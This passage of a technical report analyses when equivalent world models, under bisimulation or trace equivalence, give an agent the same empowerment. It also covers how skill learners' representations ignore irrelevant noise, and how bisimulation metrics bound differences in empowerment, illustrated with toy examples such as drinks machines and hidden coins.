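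P(a₁, y₁, …, aₙ, yₙ) = [Π π(aᵢ | a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)] × P(y₁, …, yₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ),

where Π means the product over i from 1 to n. The policy supplies the first factor and the trace probability is the second. Every policy thus produces the same distribution of records in both models. The agent has the same reachable set, whether the outcome is the last reading or the whole record, and so it has the same empowerment. Directed information also takes the same value for each policy, and its maximum is the same too.

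*Directed Information on Abstract Spaces* (Charalambous, 2012) explicitly writes directed information as a function of two families of conditional probabilities. One gives the probability of each input given the earlier inputs and outputs, which for an agent is its policy. The other gives the probability of each output given the earlier outputs and the inputs so far, which is the ratio above.

Castro and Panangaden prove the conditioning step for belief states, which are probability distributions over a model's hidden states. If two belief states have the same traces, and the agent takes the same action and gets the same observation in each, then the updated belief states also have the same traces. The lemma doesn't mention empowerment, but it implies that an agent that scores each possible next belief by its empowerment, with no feedback or with reading feedback, gets the same scores in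 both models. The agent will therefore make the same choices in both, provided it breaks ties in the same way.

The histories themselves can also serve as the states of a model, which always reproduces the original relation between actions and readings. *AI in a vat* (2025) proves that grouping histories with the same predicted futures gives a bisimulation of this model. The grouped model still generates the same readings with the same probabilities, and any two trace-equivalent models lead to the same groups. An agent that remembers its history always knows which group it is in, so in the grouped model state feedback adds nothing to reading feedback.

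Abel and colleagues define an environment as a function, with no hidden states, that takes a history ending in an action and returns probabilities for the next observation. Two trace-equivalent models are therefore the same environment, except that the function may differ on histories that never occur. Their measures of empowerment and plasticity cannot distinguish the models, because both measures depend only on the distribution of actions and observations.

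### The hidden coin

The proof fails if the agent can react to a hidden state. For example, two models could each have a display that starts at "ready". Any first action changes the display to "waiting". The agent then goes left or right, and the display turns red or green and stays that color.

*Model A* has one waiting state. Left and right each lead to red half the time and to green half the time, so chance decides the colour after the agent has acted.

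In *model B*, the first action also tosses a fair coin, which no sensor reads. The coin determines which way gives which colour, as in the visible-coin example.

For any fixed sequence that goes left or right at the second step, both models display "waiting" and then red or green with equal probability, so they have the same input-output traces. Open-loop empowerment for the final colour is 0 bits in both. Empowerment is still 0 if the agent can read feedback, because "waiting" gives no information about the coin.

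With state feedback, the agent still has 0 bits of empowerment in model A, because there is only one waiting state and so nothing to react to. In model B, it can go left after heads and right after tails, which always gives red, or do the reverse, which always gives green, so it has 1 bit. The one-step empowerment of the waiting states themselves, computed without feedback, is also 0 bits in model A and 1 bit for each waiting state in model B.

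The proof fails for the policy that always gives red. The ratio formula gives red a probability of ½ after "waiting" and left, which is correct for any agent that reacts only to readings. But an agent that follows this policy goes left only after heads, so its action carries information about the coin that is missing from the history, and the probability of red given "waiting" and left becomes 1.

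The drinks machines follow the same pattern. For one coin and one press, the values in bits are:

| Model | Open loop | Reading feedback | State feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-choice machine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin-lottery machine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Button-lottery machine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Capdepuy had already described the core of model B. In his example, a logic gate compares the agent's bit with a random one, and the agent has 1 bit of empowerment only if it knows the random bit. He also shows that knowing the state before acting never lowers average empowerment, because the average of the capacities in the separate states is at least as large as the capacity of the averaged channel.

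The gap can be as large as we like. Suppose we replace the coin with a hidden dial that has sixteen equally likely positions, and the agent has sixteen actions. The dial determines which of sixteen colours each action produces, and at each position every action produces a different colour. Empowerment with state feedback is then 4 bits. A model in which the colour is chosen at random after the action has the same traces, but its empowerment is zero.

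However, a hidden difference affects empowerment only if it changes what the actions do. Castro and Panangaden give an example of two states with the same traces that are not bisimilar, because a random event happens at the first step from one and at the second step from the other. Their example has only one action, so an agent has nothing to choose and its empowerment is zero from both states, even if it sees everything.

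An agent could use the extra bit in model B only if it could observe how the coin landed. If a sensor detected this, the result would be part of the readings, and the two models would no longer have the same traces. State feedback therefore assumes that the agent has better information than the listed sensors provide. This assumption is correct for a policy that receives a simulator's full state, but for a robot that must rely on its sensors, the extra bit reflects only how somebody wrote the model.

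### Models without randomness

These differences disappear if each action leads to exactly one next state and the agent knows where it starts. The equivalences then coincide, which Vaandrager (1991), in *Determinism → (event structure isomorphism = step sequence equivalence)*, already calls well known for most of them. The proof for world models is short. Call two states s and t related if every sequence of actions leads from both to the same reading, including the empty sequence, which leaves the agent where it is. Then:

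1. The empty sequence gives the present reading, so s and t have the same reading.
2. Let an action a lead from s to s′ and from t to t′. Any later sequence of actions from s′ gives the same reading as a followed by that sequence from s. The same is true of t′ and t.
3. Since s and t are related, those readings match, so s′ and t′ are related as well.

The relation satisfies both conditions for a bisimulation. When transitions are random, the argument fails at step 2, because the action a may lead to several states and the trace probabilities only give an average over them. In the hidden-coin example, averaging over the heads and tails states gives the same even chance as in model A, but neither state matches model A's waiting state.

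Deterministic models can still have several states with the same observation. *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (2021), which proves the same coincidence for its own kind of model, gives an example about knocking on a door. The observation stays the same after an action and changes when the agent repeats the action. A single state can't explain both steps, because the same action would have to lead from it to two different states. The model therefore needs two states with the same observation, but the agent can tell which one it is in by counting its actions.

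In a deterministic model, even possibility traces are enough to determine empowerment, provided that a refused action leaves the state and the reading unchanged, as in the drinks machines. After a given history, an action either always works or never does, and the longer sequence appears among the traces if and only if the action works. The traces therefore show what every action will do, including the ones that fail. Feedback adds nothing, so all three versions of empowerment equal the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes.

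When the outcome is the whole record, counting also shows how empowerment grows with the horizon. Mestel proves that the capacity of a deterministic system with finitely many states grows in proportion either to the number of steps n or to its logarithm, and that a polynomial-time algorithm can determine which. He measures capacity by min-entropy leakage, which is also the logarithm of a count when there is no randomness. A lamp that responds to a switch at every step gives n bits. In Mestel's example of a shared resource, the user can choose only when to start using it and when to stop, which allows about n²/2 choices, so the capacity grows like 2 log₂ n. Over 100 steps, the lamp gives 100 bits and the shared resource gives about 12.

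The condition that the agent knows its starting state is essential. Capdepuy describes an agent on a line of three cells. It can move left, move right or stay put, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. Every move is deterministic. At either end, the agent can reach two cells in one step, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If it is equally likely to be at either end and doesn't know which, each action leads to two of the three cells with equal probability, and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3 − 1 ≈ 0.58 bits.

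## Do bisimilar states always have the same empowerment?

Bisimilar states always have the same empowerment if the outcome is a sensor reading, whatever feedback the agent has. Their empowerment can differ if the outcome is the model's own state, as it is in many definitions.

Bisimilar states have the same input-output traces, so they have equal empowerment for an agent with no feedback or with reading feedback. Equal traces do not guarantee equal empowerment for an agent with state feedback, so that case remains to be settled.

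### Matching a policy class by class

The proof that follows is a derivation, since nobody seems to have published it for empowerment. Let s and t be bisimilar, and let π be a policy for an agent that starts in s and sees every state it passes through. An agent that starts in t can follow a policy π′ that looks only at classes of bisimilar states:

π′(a | c₀, a₁, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁) = P(Aᵢ = a | c₀, a₁, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁).

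The right-hand side is the chance that an agent following π from s takes action a at step i, given the classes and actions so far. The two agents then produce every history of classes and actions with the same probability:

1. Both start in the same class, c₀.
2. If their histories have had the same probabilities so far, their next actions do too, because we defined π′ that way.
3. Their next classes also have the same probabilities. Every state in class cᵢ₋₁ has the same chance of moving into a given class under a given action, so it makes no difference which of those states the agent is in.

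All the states in a class give the same reading, so the two agents also produce the same distribution of readings. The agent can therefore produce from t any distribution of readings that it can produce from s, and the converse follows by exchanging s and t. The two states have the same set of reachable distributions, so they have the same empowerment, because empowerment is the radius of that set.

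Suppose we change the free-choice drinks machine so that the coin leads to one of two "paid" states, the first with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7. Both buttons work in both states. A customer who presses coffee in the first state and tea in the second gets coffee 30% of the time. On the original machine, which has a single "paid" state, the customer can get the same result by pressing coffee with probability 0.3.

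This argument fails at step 3 for the hidden coin of the previous section. The same action leads to different colours after heads and after tails, so those two states belong to different classes. An agent that reacts to the coin is using a difference that affects later colours, so a random choice cannot replace that reaction.

The proof covers any outcome that depends only on the classes visited, such as the last reading, the whole record, or the final class. It also covers runs that end at a random time, as in the work of Ji and colleagues, provided that every state in a class has the same chance of ending the run. The result extends to the behaviour of an agent that ranks its next states by empowerment. Each action leads from two bisimilar states into the same classes with the same probabilities, so the agent gives that action the same score in both.

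One can therefore merge each class into a single state before calculating empowerment. The map from states to classes meets Zhang and colleagues' two conditions for a homomorphism between world models. It preserves readings, and the chance of entering a merged state is the sum of the chances of entering its members.

Bacci, Bacci and colleagues (2019) come close to the result in *Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances for Probabilistic Automata*. They study a distance between states that is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar, and prove that it limits how much two states can differ in their highest or lowest probability of satisfying a property such as "coffee eventually appears". Bisimilar states must therefore have the same highest and lowest probabilities.

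But the highest and lowest probabilities of each event do not determine empowerment. Suppose there are three possible readings. One reachable set has as its corners the six orderings of the probabilities 0, ⅓ and ⅔. Another has the three orderings of ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ and the three of 0, ½, ½. Every event has the same highest and lowest probability in both sets, yet empowerment is 0.67 bits for the first and 0.58 bits for the second.

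The best average scores the agent can achieve, across every possible way of scoring the final reading, determine the closed convex set of distributions over final readings that it can produce. Bisimilar states have the same best scores. With no steps left, the score depends only on the reading, which is the same throughout a class. With k steps left, the best score is the maximum over actions of the average best score with k − 1 steps left, and for each action that average is also the same throughout a class. This gives a second proof for the final reading.

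The result fails for a weaker relation that is also called bisimulation. *Distribution-based Bisimulation and Bisimulation Metric in Probabilistic Automata* (2015) compares probability distributions over states instead of individual states. Under this relation, the two hidden-coin models are equivalent, because an even mixture of "heads" and "tails" behaves like the single waiting state. The paper proves that a state-feedback policy available from one distribution may have no match from an equivalent one. In one of its examples, a policy can produce the sequence "b, e" half the time and never "b, d", but from an equivalent starting distribution the two sequences are always equally likely.

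### A state and its copies

*Raw-state empowerment* takes the model's own state as the outcome. Suppose a display reads "ready", and pressing either of two buttons changes it permanently to "lit". The original model has one lit state, and the copied model has two. All three give the same reading and never change, so they are bisimilar. The two models' "ready" states are therefore bisimilar as well.

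Raw-state empowerment depends on how the copied model picks a copy:

| Model | Raw-state empowerment (bits) | Empowerment over readings (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One lit state | 0 | 0 |
| Each button leads to its own copy | 1 | 0 |
| Each button leads to its own copy nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0 |
| A fair coin picks the copy | 0 | 0 |

With k buttons and k copies, raw-state empowerment rises from 0 to log₂ k bits, even though the agent gains no ability that it could ever notice. If the copy is random, with the same distribution for every button, the final state carries no information about the button and raw-state empowerment stays at 0.

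Such copies can easily arise, for example when a simulator stores the last button pressed, or even the whole history of actions, in a variable that affects nothing else. If each state of the 10 by 10 maze also contains a log of the agent's moves, all 3,125 five-step sequences end in different states, and raw-state empowerment is log₂ 3,125 ≈ 11.61 bits in every cell, regardless of the walls.

Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft, limits how large this discrepancy can be. Write S for the final state, Y for its reading and A for the action sequence. Since the state determines the reading,

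I(A; S) = I(A; Y) + I(A; S | Y) ≤ I(A; Y) + H(S | Y).

Raw-state empowerment is therefore at least as large as empowerment over readings, and the difference is at most the largest uncertainty about the state that can remain once the reading is known. With two copies of the lit state, this limit is 1 bit, and the model that gives each button its own copy reaches it.

If the empowerment of every state rises by the same number of bits, an agent that compares states by empowerment makes the same choices as before. Csaky proves that the risk of maximising one quantity in place of another depends on how much the difference between them varies across the options. For example, if a simulator logs button presses in only one room, the log raises raw-state empowerment there, which gives an agent that seeks raw-state empowerment a reason to go to that room.

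Klyubin and colleagues originally defined empowerment using sensor readings, so copies do not affect it. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* and *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) use the successor state instead. Gregor and colleagues use the state in which a skill ends, and Ji and colleagues use states in both their open-loop and skill-based definitions.

Most of this work assumes that the agent fully observes the state. If we treat the state itself as the reading, no two different states are bisimilar, and the theorem holds trivially. But raw-state empowerment can change when somebody merges states by a coarser standard or adds variables to a simulator.

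### Equal empowerment without bisimulation

Bisimilar states always have the same empowerment over readings, but states can have the same empowerment without being bisimilar. The two wirings of the lamp with two switches are not bisimilar, because the same switch leads to a different reading in each, yet both give the agent 1 bit. Swapping the names of the actions only reorders the rows of the channel table, and swapping "bright" and "dark" only reorders its columns, so neither changes the capacity.

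Often the right renaming depends on the state. Rosas gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted. An *MDP homomorphism* allows for this. It maps each state s to a merged state f(s), and it has a separate map gₛ for the actions in each state. In a world model, it must preserve readings and satisfy

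P̄(c | f(s), gₛ(a)) = Σ P(u | s, a), summing over the states u with f(u) = c,

where P̄ gives the transition probabilities of the merged model. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) credits the idea to Ravindran and Barto in 2001, and recalls that such a map preserves the best achievable reward. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) reports a proof that it is the same relation as *lax bisimulation*, which lets an action in one state correspond to a differently named action in another.

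An agent with state feedback loses no empowerment from such a renaming, because it always knows which action to substitute, so the matching proof still works. But the result does not extend to open-loop empowerment. In the hidden-coin model, where the coin decides which action gives which colour, lax bisimulation merges "heads" and "tails" into one state with two actions, "make red" and "make green". Empowerment before the toss is then 1 bit whatever feedback the agent gets, whereas in the original model it is 1 bit only with state feedback.

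This matters when one takes a definition from another field. *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023) defines bisimulation without regard to action names. States that are bisimilar under this definition satisfy the same formulas of PCTL, a logic for statements such as "the agent reaches the goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.9", but they can have different open-loop empowerment.

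Symmetries that also rename the readings need similar care, because merging symmetric states can lower the calculated empowerment. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) uses the mirror symmetry of a cart that balances a pole. Reflecting the cart and exchanging left and right pushes gives an equivalent situation. A state and its mirror image have the same empowerment, but merging them in the model also merges outcomes that the agent could tell apart. Suppose that a push to the left makes an upright pole lean right and a push to the right makes it lean left. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment in the original model but none in the merged model, where the two leaning positions are one state.

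Bisimulation also compares states one action at a time, which can be stricter than necessary for an agent that chooses only among longer skills. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) defines a version that compares the results of whole skills. For example, a driver deciding whether to turn left at the next junction has to know the current lane, but a driver with a skill for getting to the grocery store needs only a rough location, because the skill handles lane choice. If all skills last the same number of steps and we measure the outcome when a skill ends, the matching proof also applies to these larger classes of equivalent states.

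Some states have equal empowerment even though no renaming relates them. Suppose an agent at one junction can enter either a room with three exits or a corridor with one. At another junction, it can enter either of two rooms with two exits each. All moves are deterministic, and each exit leads to a different place, where the agent then stays. Both junctions give 1 bit over one step and 2 bits over any longer horizon, because empowerment here depends only on the number of places where the agent can end up. But the choices are spread differently over time, since an agent that enters the corridor has none left, while an agent leaving the other junction still has one whichever room it enters.

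### What a skill learner has to represent

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, ask which features of the world a skill learner's decoder needs to guess the skill. They divide the decoder's input into a *forward representation* of the start state and a *backward representation* of the later state. They assume both are minimal, meaning that two states share a representation exactly when swapping one for the other never changes the ideal guess.

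The forward representation groups states by what the agent can do next. For example, two places in a maze that differ only in the colour of the walls can share a forward representation. The backward representation groups states by how the agent could have reached them. If chance decides whether a door is locked, the same policies lead to the state beside a locked door and the state beside an unlocked one. These two states share a backward representation, even though the agent has more control when the door is unlocked.

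Bastankhah and colleagues' theorem on action relabelling concerns two start states in which every action in one has a counterpart in the other with the same distribution of next states. They prove that every skill with positive probability in the best mixture takes corresponding actions in the two states, and that the two states have equal forward representations. Their example is a game in which the buttons for jumping and crouching are swapped. The proof uses the corners of the reachable set. A skill that jumps in one state but crouches in the other produces a result that blends those of two consistent skills, so its result is not at a corner.

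The theorem requires the same raw next states, so it doesn't strictly cover a game whose controls stay swapped and whose state records the swap. The paper's experiment goes further than the theorem here, because it put a simulated point in one of two rooms and kept the room number in the state. In one room, each action had twice the effect, but the range of permitted actions was half as large. During training, the difference between the representations of matching positions in the two rooms fell quickly and then stabilised at a low level.

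Another of their experiments reproduces the copied-state example. In a small world, two states b and c had the same futures, so their forward representations were equal. Their backward representations were as different as possible because different skills led to them. When the researchers forced the decoder to treat b and c alike, empowerment at the start state fell from 0.69 nats (1 bit) to zero, so the agent's entire bit had come from choosing between two states with the same future. They conclude that a skill learner should not use a single representation as both the forward and the backward one.

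### Features that the agent cannot affect

Bastankhah and colleagues divide the state into three parts. The agent's actions affect the first part, y, but not the second, w, which influences y. The third part, e, is independent of both the actions and the rest of the state. For a sailing boat, y might be its position, w the wind and e the pattern of stars overhead. Below, x denotes y and w together.

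The paper proves that at least one best set of skills ignores e. Other best sets may react to e, so the paper adds an assumption that selects policies whose actions carry as little information about the state as possible. Under this assumption, if every value of e can lead to every other value, both representations ignore e.

At a fixed horizon n, a short derivation shows why e adds nothing to raw-state empowerment. The final value of e carries no information about the skill Z, so

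I(Xₙ, Eₙ; Z) = I(Xₙ; Z | Eₙ).

States that differ only in e are like copies picked by chance. For each final value of e, the agent's reactions to e amount to random choices that it could have made itself, so each skill gives Xₙ a distribution that the agent could have produced by reacting to x alone. The information therefore cannot exceed the capacity over x, as long as policies can depend on the step number.

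The claim about representations can fail, however, in the paper's main setting, which measures the state at a random time. The proof treats the final x and the final e as independent once the skill is known, but both depend on when the run ended. Suppose x is a lamp that the agent's first action makes either bright or dark, and that then alternates at every step whatever the agent does. Let e be a two-position clock that also changes at every step. If the run continues with probability 0.9 after each step, the lamp alone gives only about 0.002 bits about the first action, because the run is almost equally likely to end after an odd or an even number of steps. A decoder that also sees the clock can tell which it was and recover the full bit, so the representations have to include the clock even though the skills can ignore it.

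### When the learned classes match a bisimulation

Ignoring irrelevant features is useful only if the representation retains the relevant ones. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that backward representations distinguish any two states with different x if the horizon is fixed at n steps, x changes deterministically, and, for any two values of x, the agent can reach both in n steps from some starting point. The best mixture of skills must cover every outcome the agent can reach. If it left one out, a skill leading there would have infinite divergence from the average, so adding that skill would raise the information. Because x changes deterministically, its final value rules out every skill that leads to a different value, so different values of x lead to different guesses about the skill.

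The representations therefore group states exactly by x, which the paper calls the most general bisimulation that preserves all control-relevant features. In this report's terms, it is a bisimulation for a sensor that reads x. It keeps some states separate even though they have the same future. If the agent can choose between two copies of a lit state, the copy number is part of y, and the representation keeps it.

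The researchers checked the result on 50 random deterministic worlds with five states each. For every pair of states, the distance between the decoder's probabilities was 2, the largest possible value.

Without those conditions, two different states can have the same forward and backward representations. In the paper's counterexample, every action is as likely to lead to state H as to state K, so their backward representations are the same. From either state, one action always leads to J and another always leads to L. A third action leads to J with probability 0.2 from H and 0.5 from K. The best mixture of actions uses only the first two, so the forward representations are also the same, and each state has 1 bit of empowerment.

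H and K are not bisimilar, but their reachable sets are identical, so a representation that omits the difference between them still preserves everything the agent can bring about. For example, an agent in H that wants an even chance of J and L can toss a coin between the two reliable actions.

### Noise and rewards

To test these ideas at a larger scale, Bastankhah and colleagues used METRA, an existing skill-learning algorithm, in three simulated environments. They added 5 noise dimensions to a point maze that had 2 dimensions, 10 to a walking robot called Ant that had 29, and a 10 by 10 colour patch to the 64 by 64 images of a kitchen. The noise was Gaussian and correlated over time, and didn't affect anything else.

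The researchers then varied one dimension at a time. The learned representation changed at least about a thousand times more with the original dimensions than with the noise. In the maze, a linear formula could recover the position almost perfectly from the representation. In all three environments, agents that learned a task from the frozen representation earned substantially more reward than agents that learned it from the noisy state. The maze representation also remained insensitive to noise with correlations absent from training.

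The theory assumes minimal policies and representations, but METRA does not enforce either. To check whether the effect came from using small networks, the researchers enlarged the policy network from two layers to five, used an eight-layer decoder, and raised the number of skill dimensions from 2 to 16. The representation still ignored the noise. These results come from one algorithm, which uses a single representation where the theory calls for two. They are stronger evidence that irrelevant features are ignored than that all relevant ones are kept.

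Whether a representation encodes noise also depends on how the agent collects its data. AC-State, another method, learns a representation by predicting which action led from one observation to a later one. The representation encoded little of the noise when the policy that gathered the data largely ignored it, and more as the policy reacted to it more. A skill learner gathers its own data, and its objective doesn't reward reacting to noise.

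*Reward-based bisimulation*, the usual version in reinforcement learning, requires equivalent states to have equal immediate rewards for each action, instead of equal readings. Huang and colleagues recall that an optimal policy for the merged model is then also optimal in the original one.

Bastankhah and colleagues compared their approach with a neural network trained on this principle. In a maze with uncorrelated noise, the network mostly ignored the noise. When the noise was correlated over time, the network encoded much more of it, because its learned model of what happens next could predict future noise from present noise. Exact reward-based bisimulation would have merged states that differed only in noise, so the training method caused this failure. When the reward depended on only one of the two coordinates, the representation became much less sensitive to the other, although the agent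 could control both. This result follows from the definition of reward-based bisimulation.

If no cell in the 10 by 10 maze has a reward, all 100 cells are bisimilar by the reward-based definition, and merging them leaves a single state with zero empowerment at any horizon. No cells merge if each has a different reward, so every cell keeps its empowerment. In general, merging states by this definition is guaranteed to preserve empowerment over readings only if the merged states also give the same reading.

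## How much can empowerment differ between two nearly equivalent models?

For a fixed horizon, two models with nearly equal probabilities have nearly equal empowerment over readings. This guarantee weakens as the horizon grows. Over a long enough horizon, even a tiny difference in probability can leave an agent with full control in one model and almost none in the other.

Bisimulation requires transition probabilities to match exactly. Suppose the coin-lottery drinks machine picks coffee 51% of the time instead of 50%. Its "ready" state is no longer bisimilar to the original one, because the coin now leads to a working coffee button with a different probability. Yet the open-loop empowerment of one press, measured before payment, rises only from 0.5 bits to about 0.5002. Estimating probabilities from data produces errors of this size, so the guarantee for exactly bisimilar states hardly ever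 applies to a learned model.

### A distance between states

A bisimulation metric gives each pair of states a number from 0 to 1, with 0 for bisimilar states. It is built on the Kantorovich distance between probability distributions, which *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) also lists as the Earth Mover's Distance. We can think of one distribution as heaps of earth on the states, and the other as the heaps we want. Moving earth from state u to state v takes work equal to the amount moved times the distance between u and v. The Kantorovich distance is the least total work needed to turn the first set of heaps into the second.

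If all pairs of different states are at distance 1, the cost equals the *total variation*, as *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) points out. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is too strict for comparing models because it counts a move to a bisimilar copy as complete disagreement. A bisimulation metric puts bisimilar states at distance 0, so such a move adds nothing to the cost.

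The distance between two states depends on the distances between their successors, so we compute it in rounds. Set d₀(s, t) to 1 if the readings of s and t differ and to 0 if they agree. For states with the same reading, each later round is

dₙ(s, t) = max over actions a of the Kantorovich distance between P(· | s, a) and P(· | t, a), with costs dₙ₋₁.

States with different readings stay at distance 1. The value dₙ accounts for n steps, and its limit is the full bisimilarity distance. For the two lotteries, 1% of the probability must move from the state where coffee works to the state where tea works. One press is enough to distinguish those states, so the distance between them is 1, and the distance between the "ready" states is 0.01. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines a similar distance for reinforcement learning, with rewards instead of readings.

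For models without actions, *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) describes this number as the probability that two runs, generated together and matched as well as possible, ever show different labels. The idea extends to an agent that fixes its actions in advance or reacts to readings. The agent acts the same way in both runs as long as their readings have been the same, so the readings differ within n steps with probability at most dₙ.

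### A theorem from the study of information leaks

Alvim, Andrés and Palamidessi (2010) proved in *Information flow in interactive systems* that capacity is continuous in a metric of this kind. They wanted to measure how much a system reveals about secret actions when secrets and visible outputs alternate.

An ordinary channel table does not work for such a system, because the table's entries must not depend on how the inputs are chosen. In an example from Alvim's thesis, *Formal approaches to information hiding*, a website offers a cheap or an expensive product with equal probability, and either a poor or a rich buyer takes it. The offer is public and the buyer's identity is secret. If the poor buyer takes two thirds of the cheap offers and one third of the expensive ones, then two thirds of the sales to the poor buyer are of the cheap product. If the poor buyer instead takes only one sixth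 of the expensive offers, that figure rises to four fifths, although the seller has changed nothing.

Alvim and his co-authors therefore use a channel with feedback and *memory*, meaning that its outputs may depend on everything that came before. The real input is then a *reaction function*, which corresponds to a skill with reading feedback. They define capacity as the largest directed information from secrets to outputs, divided by the number of steps T.

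The purpose of proving continuity was to compute capacities. A program with a loop is the limit of a sequence of finite trees, each of which unfolds the loop further than the last. If capacity is continuous, the capacities of the trees approach that of the program. By the theorem, once T is fixed, for every tolerance ε there is a ν such that any two systems less than ν apart have capacities within ε of each other.

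This carries over to closed-loop empowerment with reading feedback and the whole record as the outcome, since multiplying by a fixed T does not affect continuity. But the theorem gives no usable number. To limit the error in the probability of each output after a given history, one step of its proof divides the distance between the systems by the smallest relevant output probability raised to the power T − 1. If that probability is 0.01 and T = 5, this multiplies the distance by 100 million.

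The theorem also requires that the system leave the choice of secrets open. In the thesis's counterexample, one program always outputs the same symbol, and the other outputs a different symbol for each of two secrets. The first program never sends the first secret, and the second sends it with probability ε. The programs seldom behave differently, so the distance between them is only ε, but the first has a capacity of 0 bits and the second has a capacity of 1 bit.

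A learned world model can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a robot has pressed a certain button once in ten thousand steps, and its model wrongly predicts that the button does nothing. The model predicts the robot's past almost perfectly but may underestimate empowerment by a full bit. A low average prediction error on logged behaviour therefore doesn't imply a low error in empowerment. The model has to be accurate for every action, including those the agent rarely takes, which is why the metric above uses the worst action.

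### A bound in bits

A short derivation gives the missing number. Suppose that, for every input, two models' distributions over the final reading differ by at most d in total variation, and that there are m possible readings. Two distributions this close have entropies that differ by at most

d log₂(m − 1) + h(d), for d up to 1 − 1/m,

where h(d) is the entropy of an event with probability d. *Tightening continuity bounds for entropies and bounds on quantum capacities* (2023) calls this Csiszár's inequality. For any mixture of inputs, the inequality limits the change in both terms of the mutual information, H(Y) and H(Y | A), because averaging distributions cannot push them further apart. The limit holds for every mixture, so it holds for the best one:

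|𝔈 − 𝔈′| ≤ 2[d log₂(m − 1) + h(d)].

*Continuity of quantum channel capacities* (2008) uses the same strategy for quantum channels, and *Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb* (2026) applies it to directed information.

If two models' next-state probabilities differ by at most 1% at each step, matched runs remain identical for five steps with probability at least 0.99⁵, so d is at most about 0.05. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves a tight limit of this kind for models without actions. With 16 readings, log₂ 15 is 3.91 and h(0.05) is 0.286, so the models' empowerment can differ by at most 2 × (0.05 × 3.91 + 0.286) ≈ 0.96 bits, almost a quarter of the 4-bit maximum.

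Half of that doubt comes from the method of proof. Run the two models side by side on the same input A, matched so that their final readings Y and Y′ differ with probability at most d. Then

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; Y, Y′) ≤ I(A; Y′) + H(Y | Y′).

By Fano's inequality, the last term, the uncertainty about Y given Y′, is at most d log₂(m − 1) + h(d). This removes the factor of 2 and lowers the bound to 0.48 bits.

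The bound cannot be tightened without knowing more about the models. Suppose sixteen inputs each produce their own reading in one model, so its empowerment is 4 bits. In the other model, the reading is wrong 5% of the time, with all fifteen wrong readings equally likely, so its empowerment is 3.52 bits. The difference exactly equals the bound.

The bound also holds for policies that use state feedback. Bacci and colleagues prove that every policy from either state has a counterpart from the other whose outcome distribution differs by at most the bisimilarity distance in total variation. We can therefore replace each skill in the best mixture with its counterpart and lose no more empowerment than the bound allows.

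Camera images would make m enormous. If there are fewer action sequences than readings, we can use d log₂ k + h(d) instead, where k is the number of sequences, because a reading can't carry more information than the agent's choice of sequence. For five steps with five actions, k is 3,125, and a d of 0.05 allows a difference of up to 0.87 bits, however detailed the images are.

Actual differences are often far smaller than the bound. For the lottery that favours coffee slightly, d is 0.01 and the bound is 0.09 bits, about 500 times the true change. The bound is closest to the actual difference when one model is nearly deterministic, because h(d) rises most steeply near d = 0. Lowering a lamp's reliability from 100% to 99% reduces empowerment by 0.081 bits, while lowering it from 90% to 89% reduces empowerment by 0.031 bits, and from 60% to 59% by 0.006 bits.

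### Can the agent still rank its options?

An agent that seeks empowerment compares the empowerment calculated for two states, and either value may be wrong. The comparison is certain to be right only if the values differ by more than the sum of their error bounds.

In the 10 by 10 maze, the cells' five-step empowerment values span about 2.1 bits. With 100 readings and an error of 1% per step, each value is uncertain by up to 0.62 bits, so the order of two cells is guaranteed only if their values differ by more than 1.24 bits. To distinguish a cell that reaches 46 others from one that reaches 45, the error per step would need to be below about 0.02%.

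The guarantee is so weak because it has to cover errors that raise one state's value while lowering another's. An error shared by all states, such as overlooking a motor that slips equally often everywhere, mostly preserves the ranking of states. The errors that can disrupt the ranking are local, such as treating an unreliable door as reliable.

A designer can also collect more data where the comparison is close. *Maximal-Capacity Discrete Memoryless Channel Identification* (2024) studies how to pick the channel with the highest capacity from estimated probabilities. It bounds the error by expressing capacity as a radius, with the same formula that applies to the reachable set, but it requires the centre to give every output a minimum probability. Without that minimum, a small change in a rare output's probability can greatly change the divergence from the centre.

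### When small errors accumulate

Suppose one model contains a lamp with a perfect switch. In a second model, the wire has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, after which the lamp stays dark. The outcome is the lamp's final reading:

| Steps | Chance that the wire has broken | Perfect wire (bits) | Fragile wire (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 1 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 99% | 1 | 0.003 |

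At any given horizon, we can bring the two values as close as we like by making the wire stronger. But however strong the wire is, the values separate again at a long enough horizon.

The full bisimilarity distance has no time horizon, so an arbitrarily small change in a transition probability can move it from 0 to 1. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, compare a coin that stays on heads forever with one that is tossed until it lands on tails. If tails has probability 0, the two are bisimilar and the distance is 0, but any positive probability makes the distance 1, because the second coin is then certain to land on tails eventually. A fair coin and a slightly biased one, both tossed forever, are also at distance 1, because their long-run frequencies of heads differ. If both are instead tossed only until the first tails, a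 bias of ε gives a distance of at most 2ε.

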